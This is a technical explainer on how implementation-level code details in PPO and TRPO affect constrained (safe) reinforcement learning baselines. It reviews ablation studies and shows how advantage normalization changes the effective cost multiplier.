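# How code-level details of PPO and TRPO change safe reinforcement learning baselines

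## Constrained reinforcement learning and the algorithms behind its baselines

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to increase a numerical reward through trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent avoid harm. Its most common form, constrained reinforcement learning, sets a numerical limit on how much harm the agent may cause on average. Researchers who propose a new algorithm in this field usually compare it with three older ones: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). These baselines extend two general-purpose algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and inherit both their mathematics and their code. The code contains choices that published descriptions mention only briefly or leave out, such as how to rescale inputs or set a neural network's starting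 weights. These code-level details can change how much reward a baseline obtains and how safely it behaves, which can change the result of the comparison.

### Policies, returns and advantages

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network with parameters θ. At step t the agent observes the state s_t, samples an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return. Most algorithms multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor, often 0.99, so that distant rewards count for less.

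The value function V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is positive when an action is better than the policy's average behavior in that state, and training makes such actions more likely.

The true V is unknown, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. Programs then commonly turn the critic's predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

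$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Each δ is a prediction error. Suppose the critic predicted 10 in the current state, the reward was 2, and the critic predicts 9 in the next state. With γ = 0.99, δ is 2 + 8.91 − 10 = 0.91, so the step went slightly better than expected. The parameter λ_GAE, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier λ below, sets how much later errors count. At 0, the advantage estimate is δ_t alone, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's mistakes. At 1, it is the observed discounted return minus V(s_t), which is noisy but not biased by those mistakes. Usual settings are 0.95 or 0.97, so the critic's quality still affects the policy.

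### The constrained problem

Constrained reinforcement learning introduces a cost c_t, separate from the reward, and a limit d:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, to measure progress on it. In one task, a small robot that can turn and drive must reach a green circle, after which a new circle appears somewhere else. The floor also has circular hazards that the robot can drive through without resistance. The robot earns reward for approaching and reaching goals, and each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25,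 so a policy may spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. Driving straight through a hazard is often the quickest way to the next goal, so earning more reward can conflict with keeping the cost low.

The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a policy meets it exactly if it spends no steps in hazards for nine episodes and 250 steps in hazards in the tenth.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred enormous costs, while with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A designer can set a limit on time spent in hazardous areas in advance, but cannot know which weight will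 produce it.

### TRPO and PPO

A batch of experience is collected with one policy, and estimates based on it become less accurate as the policy changes. TRPO and PPO are both designed to make large policy updates while keeping the new policy close enough to the old one that the batch is still informative.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used an explicit limit. In compact form, TRPO solves

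$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t|s_t)}\hat A_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot|s_t),\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t))\big]\le\delta$$

The objective is a surrogate for the true return. It applies the new action probabilities to states that the old policy visited, and matches the return only for small policy changes. The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, and its limit δ (a constant, unrelated to the prediction error δ_t) defines the trust region. The TRPO experiments used δ = 0.01.

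To find the step, TRPO approximates the surrogate linearly, using its gradient g, and the KL divergence quadratically, using a matrix F. The best direction is then F⁻¹g. For a network with thousands of parameters, F is too large to invert, so TRPO uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of F with vectors. Ten iterations were enough in the original work. TRPO scales the step so that the approximate KL divergence equals δ. A line search then shrinks the step as needed until the actual surrogate improves and the actual KL divergence is within the limit. In the procedure described in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the old policy stays in place if no step passes. The TRPO paper reports that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps large enough to ruin performance.

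PPO does away with the matrix. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, took the probability ratio ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_old(a_t|s_t) and clipped it:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

With ε = 0.2, if an action starts at probability 0.10, raising its probability increases PPO's clipped objective only up to 0.12 when its advantage is positive, and lowering it increases the objective only down to 0.08 when its advantage is negative. Clipping allows many ordinary gradient steps on the same batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39.

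Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further from the old one but does not prevent it from moving. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page in OpenAI's teaching resource Spinning Up, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one and that implementations use various tricks to prevent this. Spinning Up's code stops taking gradient steps once the average KL divergence between the two policies passes a threshold. The algorithm printed in the PPO paper has no such rule and makes a fixed number of passes over the data.

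### Two ways to add the cost

All three baselines train a second critic to predict future cost and apply GAE to the costs to get a cost advantage Â^C alongside the reward advantage Â^R. They differ in how they use Â^C.

The Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price. They look for a policy that maximizes, and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes, the quantity J_R − λ(J_C − d). The policy update is ordinary TRPO or PPO with Â^R − λÂ^C in place of the advantage. The multiplier follows the measured cost Ĵ_C:

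$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

With a learning rate η of 0.01, a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 60, λ rises by 0.35. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and falls once the cost drops below it. Because λ lags behind the policy, violations during training are normal, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking these methods for a hard safety filter.

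This one-line rule has variants. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, updated λ with Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first update, that estimate equals the gradient's size, so λ moves by about the learning rate whether the policy exceeds the limit by 50 or 150. Under the plain rule, exceeding the limit by 150 moves λ three times as far as exceeding it by 50.

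At each update, CPO estimates how a small change in the policy would alter both reward and cost. It then picks the step inside TRPO's trust region that gains the most reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. If no such step exists, it takes one that only reduces cost. CPO computes the multiplier that weights cost against reward from scratch at each update, whereas other methods learn it over many updates. A method with a learned multiplier guarantees a safe policy only at convergence. Achiam and colleagues' theory for CPO bounds the worst-case violation at every update, although the working algorithm only approximates the step that the theory covers.

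### One training iteration

In Ray and colleagues' runs with the simpler robots, the program began each iteration by collecting 30,000 steps of experience, or 30 episodes, and a full training run had about 333 iterations. The program goes through the following stages in each iteration.

| Stage | What the program does | Where code-level details enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Runs the current policy and stores observations, actions, rewards and costs | Starting weights of the networks; scaling of observations, rewards and costs |
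| Estimate advantages | Applies GAE once to rewards and once to costs | Advantage normalization (subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation), or subtraction of the mean alone |
| Update the policy | Combines the two advantages and takes PPO's many small steps or one trust-region step | Rescaling of the combined advantage; early stopping; a cap on gradient size; learning-rate annealing (shrinking PPO's step size over training) |
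| Update the critics | Fits each critic to the returns or costs that followed | Value clipping (limiting how far a prediction may move in one update); learning-rate annealing |
| Update λ (Lagrangian methods only) | Compares average episode cost with d | Optimizer, starting value and upper bound of λ; units of the measured cost |

The order of the stages can vary. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a widely used library, describes updating the multiplier after the policy, but the code it prints updates the multiplier first. When the multiplier is updated first, the policy update uses a value that already reflects the current batch of episodes, rather than one left over from the previous batch.

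Many of the table's entries are settings in OmniSafe's configuration. They control whether to normalize observations, rewards, costs and each kind of advantage, whether to decay the learning rate, how to initialize the weights, and whether to stop early. Anyone who runs the library's PPO-Lagrangian without changing these settings uses the default for each.

Multiplier settings also differ widely between papers. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shielding (a method that overrides unsafe actions), started the multiplier of its Lagrangian baselines at 10 or 100 and capped it at 100. Tetteh and Fleming set no cap. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a method that learns its multiplier, which they started at 0 by default. When they started it at 1,000 on their simplest robot, the policy kept to the limit but could lose much of its return. Because the tasks differ, both high and low starting values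 may be reasonable, but a learner that starts at 10 initially weights cost ten times as heavily as reward, while one that starts at 0 ignores cost until the multiplier first rises.

### Why these three, and why their strength matters

CPO came first, as a general method with a guarantee for every update. Ray and colleagues later tested it on Safety Gym alongside PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and published the results as baselines for future work. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that the benchmark results showed CPO's limits and led him back to Lagrangian methods. These methods are also easy to add to working PPO code, since they require little more than a cost critic and a multiplier.

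Later papers still use these baselines. *RECREG* used all three. *CSPO* (2026) includes PPO-Lagrangian and CPO among its eleven baselines on nine tasks, *CAPSULE* (2026) includes both Lagrangian methods, and the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes PPO-Lagrangian and still sets the limit at 25.

A paper that introduces a new algorithm compares it with baselines, and anything that weakens a baseline makes the new algorithm look better. If a PPO-Lagrangian baseline gets low reward because its observations were badly scaled, part of the new algorithm's apparent advantage comes from that scaling. Ray and colleagues cautioned that they had tuned their settings by hand and that their results did not show the best each algorithm could do.

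Constrained problems make this worse, because a baseline can fail in two ways. A baseline that penalizes cost too heavily stays safe but earns little reward, and one that penalizes it too lightly exceeds the limit. Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Applied literally with a limit of 25, their rule ranks a baseline with a return of 20 and a cost of 26 below a new method with a return of 5 and a cost of 24. A code-level detail that shifts average cost by two steps per episode could reverse that ranking.

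Some papers match the underlying algorithms when they compare methods. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a learned-multiplier method that used the same trust-region updates. *SteinGate* (2026) compares a new method mainly with baselines that use TRPO, then adds PPO versions of some to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the safety mechanism. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses PPO-Lagrangian only on the tasks where PPO had also trained the policy under test. These controls match only the algorithm family, and two programs called PPO can still differ in most rows of the table. Ray and colleagues took the PPO in their benchmark from Spinning Up, and they note in one sentence that this version uses early stopping instead of other regularizers that PPO implementations typically include.

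## Algorithm or code: what explains PPO's lead over TRPO

In Schulman and colleagues' tests, PPO learned more than TRPO from the same amount of experience. The usual explanation was PPO's clipped objective. But the PPO program in Baselines, OpenAI's public code library, also differed from the TRPO program in ways unrelated to clipping. If those differences produced the lead, a gap between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in a safety paper may also come from the surrounding code rather than from how each method limits a policy update.

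### What counts as a code-level detail

A code-level detail changes how training runs, but the published description of the algorithm barely or never mentions it. Hyperparameters are numbers that the description presents as adjustable, such as PPO's clipping range ε or TRPO's limit δ on the KL divergence. A number can also be a code-level detail if nobody reports it. For example, Adam, the optimizer in most PPO programs, adds a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The Baselines code sets this constant to 10⁻⁵, while PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, an ICLR Blog Track post that reconstructs the Baselines program, reports that the PPO paper does not mention the constant and that the program has no setting for it.

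A bug is code that differs from what the programmer meant to write. PPO is supposed to shuffle each batch and split it into minibatches, so that every pass uses every step of experience. Some implementations instead draw each minibatch at random and may never use part of the data. The ICLR Blog Track post lists this as a common mistake.

An algorithmic change alters the objective or constraint that defines the method. As a rough test, a change is code-level if it can be added to another algorithm without making that algorithm a different method. TRPO with reward scaling is still TRPO, but replacing its KL limit with clipping produces a different method.

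Early stopping, which the Safety Gym baselines took from Spinning Up, could count as either a code-level detail or part of the algorithm. It takes a few lines of code, and any method that makes many gradient steps on one batch can use it. But it also limits how far an update moves the policy, which is the purpose of clipping. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) replaces clipping with early stopping and presents the result as a new algorithm.

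It can also be hard to tell an implementation detail from a bug. Most simulated tasks cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. The Baselines code treats this cutoff as a real ending and assumes that no reward would have followed. For a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99, the critic's target at the last step is therefore 1, although it would be about 100 if the episode continued. The ICLR Blog Track post calls this treatment wrong but keeps it to reproduce the original code faithfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the treatment of time limits the most consequential implementation detail, whereas *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) found no effect in tasks with 1,000-step episodes. In Safety Gym, even the right treatment is debatable, because costs after step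 1,000 do not count toward the cost limit.

### The details in OpenAI's PPO code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine additions in the Baselines PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out.

| Detail | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the critic's prediction may usefully move from its previous value, with the same ε as for the policy |
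| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards |
| Orthogonal initialization | Starts the weights as orthogonal matrices, with a scale that varies by layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Shrinks Adam's step size during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a preset range, usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalization | Shifts and scales each input to mean 0 and variance 1 |
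| Observation clipping | Cuts inputs off at a preset range, usually ±10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between network layers |
| Global gradient clipping | Shrinks the combined gradient of policy and critic when its length exceeds 0.5 |

The ICLR Blog Track list is longer because it covers everything a programmer needs to reproduce the official results. Thirteen of its 37 items apply to any task, nine to Atari games, nine to robot control, five to networks with memory, and one to tasks in which the agent chooses several discrete actions at once. Not all of them are code-level details in the sense used here, since the post labels the clipped objective and GAE as theory. The list also includes advantage normalization, which is absent from the shorter list of nine.

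### Three TRPO programs, three results

Researchers had reason to distrust comparisons between PPO and TRPO before anyone listed these code-level details. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) attributed differences in TRPO baseline results between papers to unreported hyperparameters.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three TRPO programs with the same hyperparameters: the original code, the version in the rllab library, and the Baselines version that the PPO paper had used. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the original code reached an average return of 1,939, rllab 834 and Baselines 205. PPO reached 2,201 in the same experiments. Its lead was therefore 1,996 over the Baselines program and 262 over the original code, and the standard errors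 of 323 for PPO and 140 for the original TRPO could account for the smaller gap. The order changed on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the Baselines TRPO scored 2,828, slightly above PPO's 2,790, and rllab's scored 1,303.

Each of these averages comes from only five runs, and Henderson and colleagues also showed that five-run averages can differ by chance alone. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Some of the gap between the three programs may therefore be due to chance, and the experiment could not show which lines of code caused the rest.

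### Separating the update rule from the details

To find out which details mattered, Engstrom and colleagues switched them on and off inside one program. They lacked the computing power to test every combination of all nine, so they tested the 16 combinations of the first four in the table: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing. For each combination, they trained PPO with a range of learning rates and five random seeds, then kept the learning rate with the best average. Without this separate tuning, a detail can look useful only because it suits the learning rate the experimenter picked.

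The comparison used 80 agents on each of two tasks, Humanoid and the two-legged Walker2d. For each code-level detail, 40 of the 80 agents had it on and 40 had it off. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each shifted the distribution of final rewards on both tasks, and the highest rewards required all three. Value clipping showed no comparable benefit.

The larger experiment tested both update rules with and without the code-level details. PPO-M ("minimal") is PPO without the details, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. Each average below comes from at least 80 agents, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

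| Program | Details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| PPO-M | no | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |

Without the details, PPO's lead over TRPO disappears on Walker2d and shrinks to about 90 or 100 on the other two tasks. To sum up the pattern, Engstrom and colleagues defined two metrics, the average algorithmic improvement (AAI) and the average code-level improvement (ACLI):

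$$\text{AAI}=\max\{|\text{PPO}-\text{TRPO+}|,\ |\text{PPO-M}-\text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\text{ACLI}=\max\{|\text{PPO}-\text{PPO-M}|,\ |\text{TRPO+}-\text{TRPO}|\}$$

Despite their names, both metrics take a maximum and discard the sign. The four differences behind them are more informative:

| Change | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding details to PPO | +557 | +371 | +132 |
| Adding details to TRPO | +259 | +423 | +444 |
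| Replacing TRPO with PPO, without details | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| Replacing TRPO with PPO, with details | +242 | +47 | −224 |
| **AAI** | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| **ACLI** | 557 | 423 | 444 |

The paper gives the Hopper ACLI as 421, though its averages give 423. On all three tasks the ACLI is at least about twice the AAI, which appears to show clearly that code-level details matter more than the choice of algorithm.

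On Humanoid, however, the 444 is what the details add to TRPO only. They add 132 to PPO, less than the 224 gained by switching from PPO with details to TRPO+. The AAI of 224 also does not show that TRPO+ is the one ahead. PPO leads TRPO by 88 without the details but trails by 224 with them, so which update rule is better on Humanoid depends on the details.

The overall pattern holds with plain averages instead of maxima. The details add 408 on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid, averaged over the two update rules. Using PPO instead of TRPO adds 93 on Walker2d and 73 on Hopper but subtracts 68 on Humanoid, where the average is small because a gain and a larger loss partly cancel. The paper's conclusion that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the details are fixed is too strong. The confidence intervals do not overlap in three of the six comparisons between PPO and TRPO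 on equal terms: Walker2d with the details, and Humanoid with and without them.

Engstrom and colleagues did not compare PPO and TRPO+ on fully equal terms, because they searched over more settings for TRPO+. For PPO, they copied the code-level details from Baselines and searched over the critic's learning rate, the clipping range and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO+, they also searched over combinations of the details and added a schedule for the KL limit as a counterpart to annealing. The winning Humanoid settings for TRPO+ include a gradient-clipping threshold of 0.5 and a GAE parameter of 0.85, while those listed for PPO include a threshold of −1, which apparently means no clipping, and a GAE parameter of 0.95. Part of TRPO+'s lead of 224 may therefore come from the wider search.

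### PPO without clipping

If code-level details explain much of PPO's performance, clipping may contribute little. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by setting ε to 10³², which in practice removes the clip, and tuning the other settings. The resulting variant, PPO-NoClip, scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It had a higher mean score than PPO-M on every task, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d. It roughly matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but scored 425 lower on Walker2d, where the intervals do not overlap.

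PPO-NoClip did far better in these tests than the objective without clipping did in the PPO paper, where it scored worse on average than a random policy. The learning rates probably explain much of the difference. The policy learning rates selected in the search for PPO-NoClip were 0.00002 to 0.00007, which is 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those for PPO on the same tasks. Smaller steps can keep the new policy close to the old one without clipping. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) repeated the test on eight MuJoCo tasks and also found that PPO without clipping, at a small learning rate, kept the average KL divergence between successive policies within bounds.

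The optimizer matters so much because PPO's clipping takes effect only after an action's probability ratio has left the clipping range. Each update starts with the new policy equal to the old one, so every ratio is exactly 1, inside the range. The first gradient step is therefore the same as on the unclipped objective, and its length depends on the learning rate and the size of the gradient. Suppose that step moves one action's ratio from 1 to 1.5 when the limit is 1.2. If the action's advantage is negative, the ratio should have fallen, and the gradient remains to correct it. If the advantage is positive, the action's gradient is now zero, so it neither raises the ratio further nor brings it back. Gradients from other actions still change the shared network weights and may push the ratio further. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) traces PPO's need for extra safeguards, such as early stopping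 and adaptive learning rates, to this lack of corrective gradients.

Engstrom and colleagues recorded the largest ratio and the average KL divergence every 25 updates on Humanoid. PPO and PPO-M both consistently exceeded the ratio limit of 1 + ε, even though clipping is meant to limit the ratio. TRPO, which does not target the ratio, exceeded the limit too. All three kept the average KL divergence small, but the code-level details changed how it varied during training. In PPO-M it rose as training went on, while in PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Measurements on data not used in the updates were similar.

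In a constrained problem, moving the policy too far in one update makes the estimates of both reward and cost unreliable. A PPO-Lagrangian implementation relies partly on annealing, early stopping or a small learning rate to limit how far the policy moves, whereas TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO limit this directly.

### Does code matter more than the algorithm?

The case that Engstrom and colleagues make rests on four premises:

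1. The original comparison gave PPO details that the TRPO program lacked.
2. Adding the details raises reward under either update rule.
3. Once both programs have the details, or both lack them, replacing TRPO with PPO changes reward less.
4. Clipping, the supposed source of PPO's lead, is not needed for high reward.

From these they conclude that the details account for most of PPO's improvement over TRPO.

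The evidence that the code-level details help is strong. They raise the average in all six comparisons, and the confidence intervals never overlap. The claim that the update rule matters less holds clearly on Hopper. On Walker2d it depends on the starting point, since adding the details to TRPO raises the average by 259 and then switching to PPO raises it by almost as much, 242. The claim fails for PPO on Humanoid. The claim about clipping holds on two of the three tasks if the programmer can retune everything else.

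The conclusion can be checked without the two metrics. Full PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Plain TRPO can be turned into full PPO by adding the code-level details and then changing the update rule, or by doing the same in reverse order. On Walker2d the details contribute 259 if added first and 557 if added last. On Hopper they contribute 423 or 371, and on Humanoid 444 or 132. They account for more than half of PPO's lead in every case, but the lowest share is 52%, on Walker2d when they are added first, and the wider search for TRPO+ may have inflated that figure.

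On three simulated robot locomotion tasks, which had a reward but no cost signal, most of PPO's lead over TRPO came from code-level details. This does not show that the choice of algorithm matters little in general. PPO and TRPO use the same advantage estimates and pursue nearly the same objective, so a small difference between them is not evidence about less similar methods.

Summaries of the study often omit these limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* discusses it under the heading "Implementation Dominates Algorithmic Innovation" and describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full algorithm, which the Walker2d result contradicts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm," which is more defensible.

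### A larger study with a different answer

The same year, Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google examined more than 50 design choices by training over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They wrote one program in which every choice was a setting, and checked that it came close to PPO's published results when it used the same settings as OpenAI Baselines.

When the researchers picked every setting at random, almost no configuration learned, because one bad value can ruin a run. Changing one setting at a time avoids this but misses interactions, such as a minibatch size that works only with a certain learning rate. The researchers therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, varied the settings within one group at random, and held the rest close to the Baselines defaults. Each configuration ran with three seeds, and its score was the median of their average returns over training, so a configuration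 that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level slowly. To compare two options, they took the 95th percentile of the scores of configurations using each one, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 20 random configurations.

One group of experiments tested the policy loss, the formula that turns advantages into a policy update. The study compared six losses, drawing 2,000 configurations per task that also varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and each loss's own hyperparameters. Each configuration was trained with three seeds, for a total of 30,000 agents. PPO's loss performed best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. With each loss at its best hyperparameter value, PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three. The two losses that did nothing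 to keep the new policy near the old one performed worse on all five tasks.

This seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, but TRPO was not among the six losses. The two findings are compatible if limiting the size of an update matters a great deal and the choice between PPO's and TRPO's methods of limiting it matters less. The design may also have favored PPO, since the settings outside the group came from a PPO program. The study's PPO loss differed slightly from the published one in its lower clipping limit, which was 1/(1+ε) instead of 1−ε (0.83 instead of 0.80 at ε = 0.2). Andrychowicz and colleagues mention in a footnote that both versions are in use.

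### Later tests

Both studies are now six years old, and later experiments have tested parts of each. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020), which proposes a rival algorithm, ran TRPO and PPO with and without code-level details. TRPO did consistently better than PPO in both cases, so PPO had no lead to explain in that code. The averages for the versions with code-level details come from five runs each.

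In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) questioned whether findings from the usual benchmarks, MuJoCo and Atari, carry over to other settings. They described three situations outside those benchmarks in which standard PPO fails, and showed that a different objective or a different form of policy prevents the failures. Constrained RL programs often reuse design choices that earlier researchers made on those reward-only benchmarks.

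Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021) challenged the broad claim most directly in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added a final layer to the policy network that moves the action distribution for each state back inside a trust region, whereas TRPO limits only the average change across states. They compared this method with full PPO and with PPO-M, a version of PPO with the same few code-level details as their own method: observation normalization, network architecture and initialization. Each final return below is an average over 40 seeds.

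| Task | PPO-M | PPO | Trust-region layer (KL version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,321 | 2,515 | 2,476 |
| Walker2d | 2,771 | 3,447 | 3,583 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,272 | 2,880 | 4,255 |
| Ant | 2,783 | 2,852 | 3,335 |
| Humanoid | 5,172 | 4,969 | 5,510 |

Adding the remaining code-level details to PPO helped on three tasks and hurt on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Changing the update rule without adding those details helped on all five tasks, and by more than the extra details did on every task except Hopper. Otto and colleagues had reason to tune their own method well, but their result shows that an algorithmic change can matter more than code-level details.

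The Humanoid runs by Otto and colleagues may also explain why the two studies disagree about the value of the code-level details on that task. A fifth of the way through training, PPO had reached 1,723 and PPO-M only 604, yet PPO-M finished slightly ahead. In the study by Engstrom and colleagues, the two agents finished at 806 and 674, scores typical of early training in the later study. The details may speed up learning on Humanoid without raising the final result. Otto and colleagues also found that the KL divergence changed erratically in PPO-M and more steadily in PPO, a difference they attributed mostly to learning-rate annealing.

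*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proved that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample. That strength is zero for most samples and, for those that clipping would switch off, just enough to cancel their gradient. To isolate the effect of the policy loss, the paper then compared clipping with two ordinary KL penalties that apply one strength to the whole batch, either fixed or adjusted between batches. All three versions used the same code, including initialization, annealing, normalization and value clipping. Over five seeds, they performed about equally on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and two simpler tasks. On Ant, clipping scored 2,193, the adjusted penalty 159 and the fixed penalty 16, and on Humanoid they scored 660, 553 and 342. Because the rest of the code was identical, the loss alone determined whether the Ant learned to walk.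 However, the penalty strengths were chosen on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Hopper, so a penalty tuned on Ant might have closed some of the gap.

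## Advantage normalization and the price of cost

Engstrom and colleagues trained their agents on reward alone, so there was only one set of advantages, and normalizing it mainly changes the size of the whole policy update. A constrained method has a second set of advantages, for cost, and the Lagrange multiplier λ is supposed to set how heavily cost counts against reward. If a program rescales the two sets by different factors, the policy update weights cost by a value other than λ, called the effective multiplier.

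### Three ways to normalize two advantages

Every step in a batch has a reward advantage Â^R and a cost advantage Â^C. Let μ_r and σ_r be the batch mean and standard deviation of the reward advantages, and μ_c and σ_c those of the cost advantages.

Some programs normalize each set separately and then combine them:

$$\frac{\hat A^R-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\lambda\,\frac{\hat A^C-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\Big[(\hat A^R-\mu_r)-\lambda\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_c}(\hat A^C-\mu_c)\Big]$$

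The factor 1/σ_r outside the brackets scales the whole update. The effective multiplier is λσ_r/σ_c, the number of units of reward that one unit of cost counts for inside the brackets.

Other programs normalize the reward advantages but only center the cost advantages, which means subtracting their mean without dividing:

$$\frac{\hat A^R-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\lambda(\hat A^C-\mu_c)=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\Big[(\hat A^R-\mu_r)-\lambda\sigma_r(\hat A^C-\mu_c)\Big]$$

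Here the effective multiplier is λσ_r. If a program instead combines the raw advantages and then normalizes the result, both terms have the same divisor and the effective multiplier is λ.

Suppose that σ_r = 0.5 and σ_c = 0.1. The same λ then produces three different prices:

| Procedure | Effective multiplier | Price when λ = 1 | λ needed for a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize each set separately | λσ_r/σ_c | 5 | 0.2 |
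| Normalize reward, only center cost | λσ_r | 0.5 | 2 |
| Combine, then normalize | λ | 1 | 1 |

These differences can determine whether training makes an action more or less likely. For example, a robot might cut across the edge of a hazard, with a reward advantage 0.4 above the batch mean and a cost advantage 0.3 above it. If a unit of cost counts as much as a unit of reward, the shortcut is worth taking, since 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. But with λ = 1 and separate normalization, the program computes 0.4/0.5 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.2 and makes the shortcut less likely. If the cost advantage were 0.6 above the mean, the shortcut would not be worth taking under the same weighting, since 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. But a program that normalizes reward advantages and only centers cost advantages would compute 0.4/0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2 and make the shortcut more likely.

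Subtracting the means does not change the price. It also does not change the expected direction of an update's first gradient step, because a constant added to every advantage cancels out on average. It can matter on later steps, since PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

### What the libraries do

OmniSafe's data buffer has one switch for standardizing reward advantages and another, `standardized_adv_c`, for cost advantages. The reward switch subtracts the batch mean and divides by the standard deviation, σ_r, plus 10⁻⁸. The cost switch only subtracts the mean, although the accompanying comment describes the same treatment for both. The effective multiplier is therefore λσ_r with the reward switch on and λ with it off, regardless of the cost switch.

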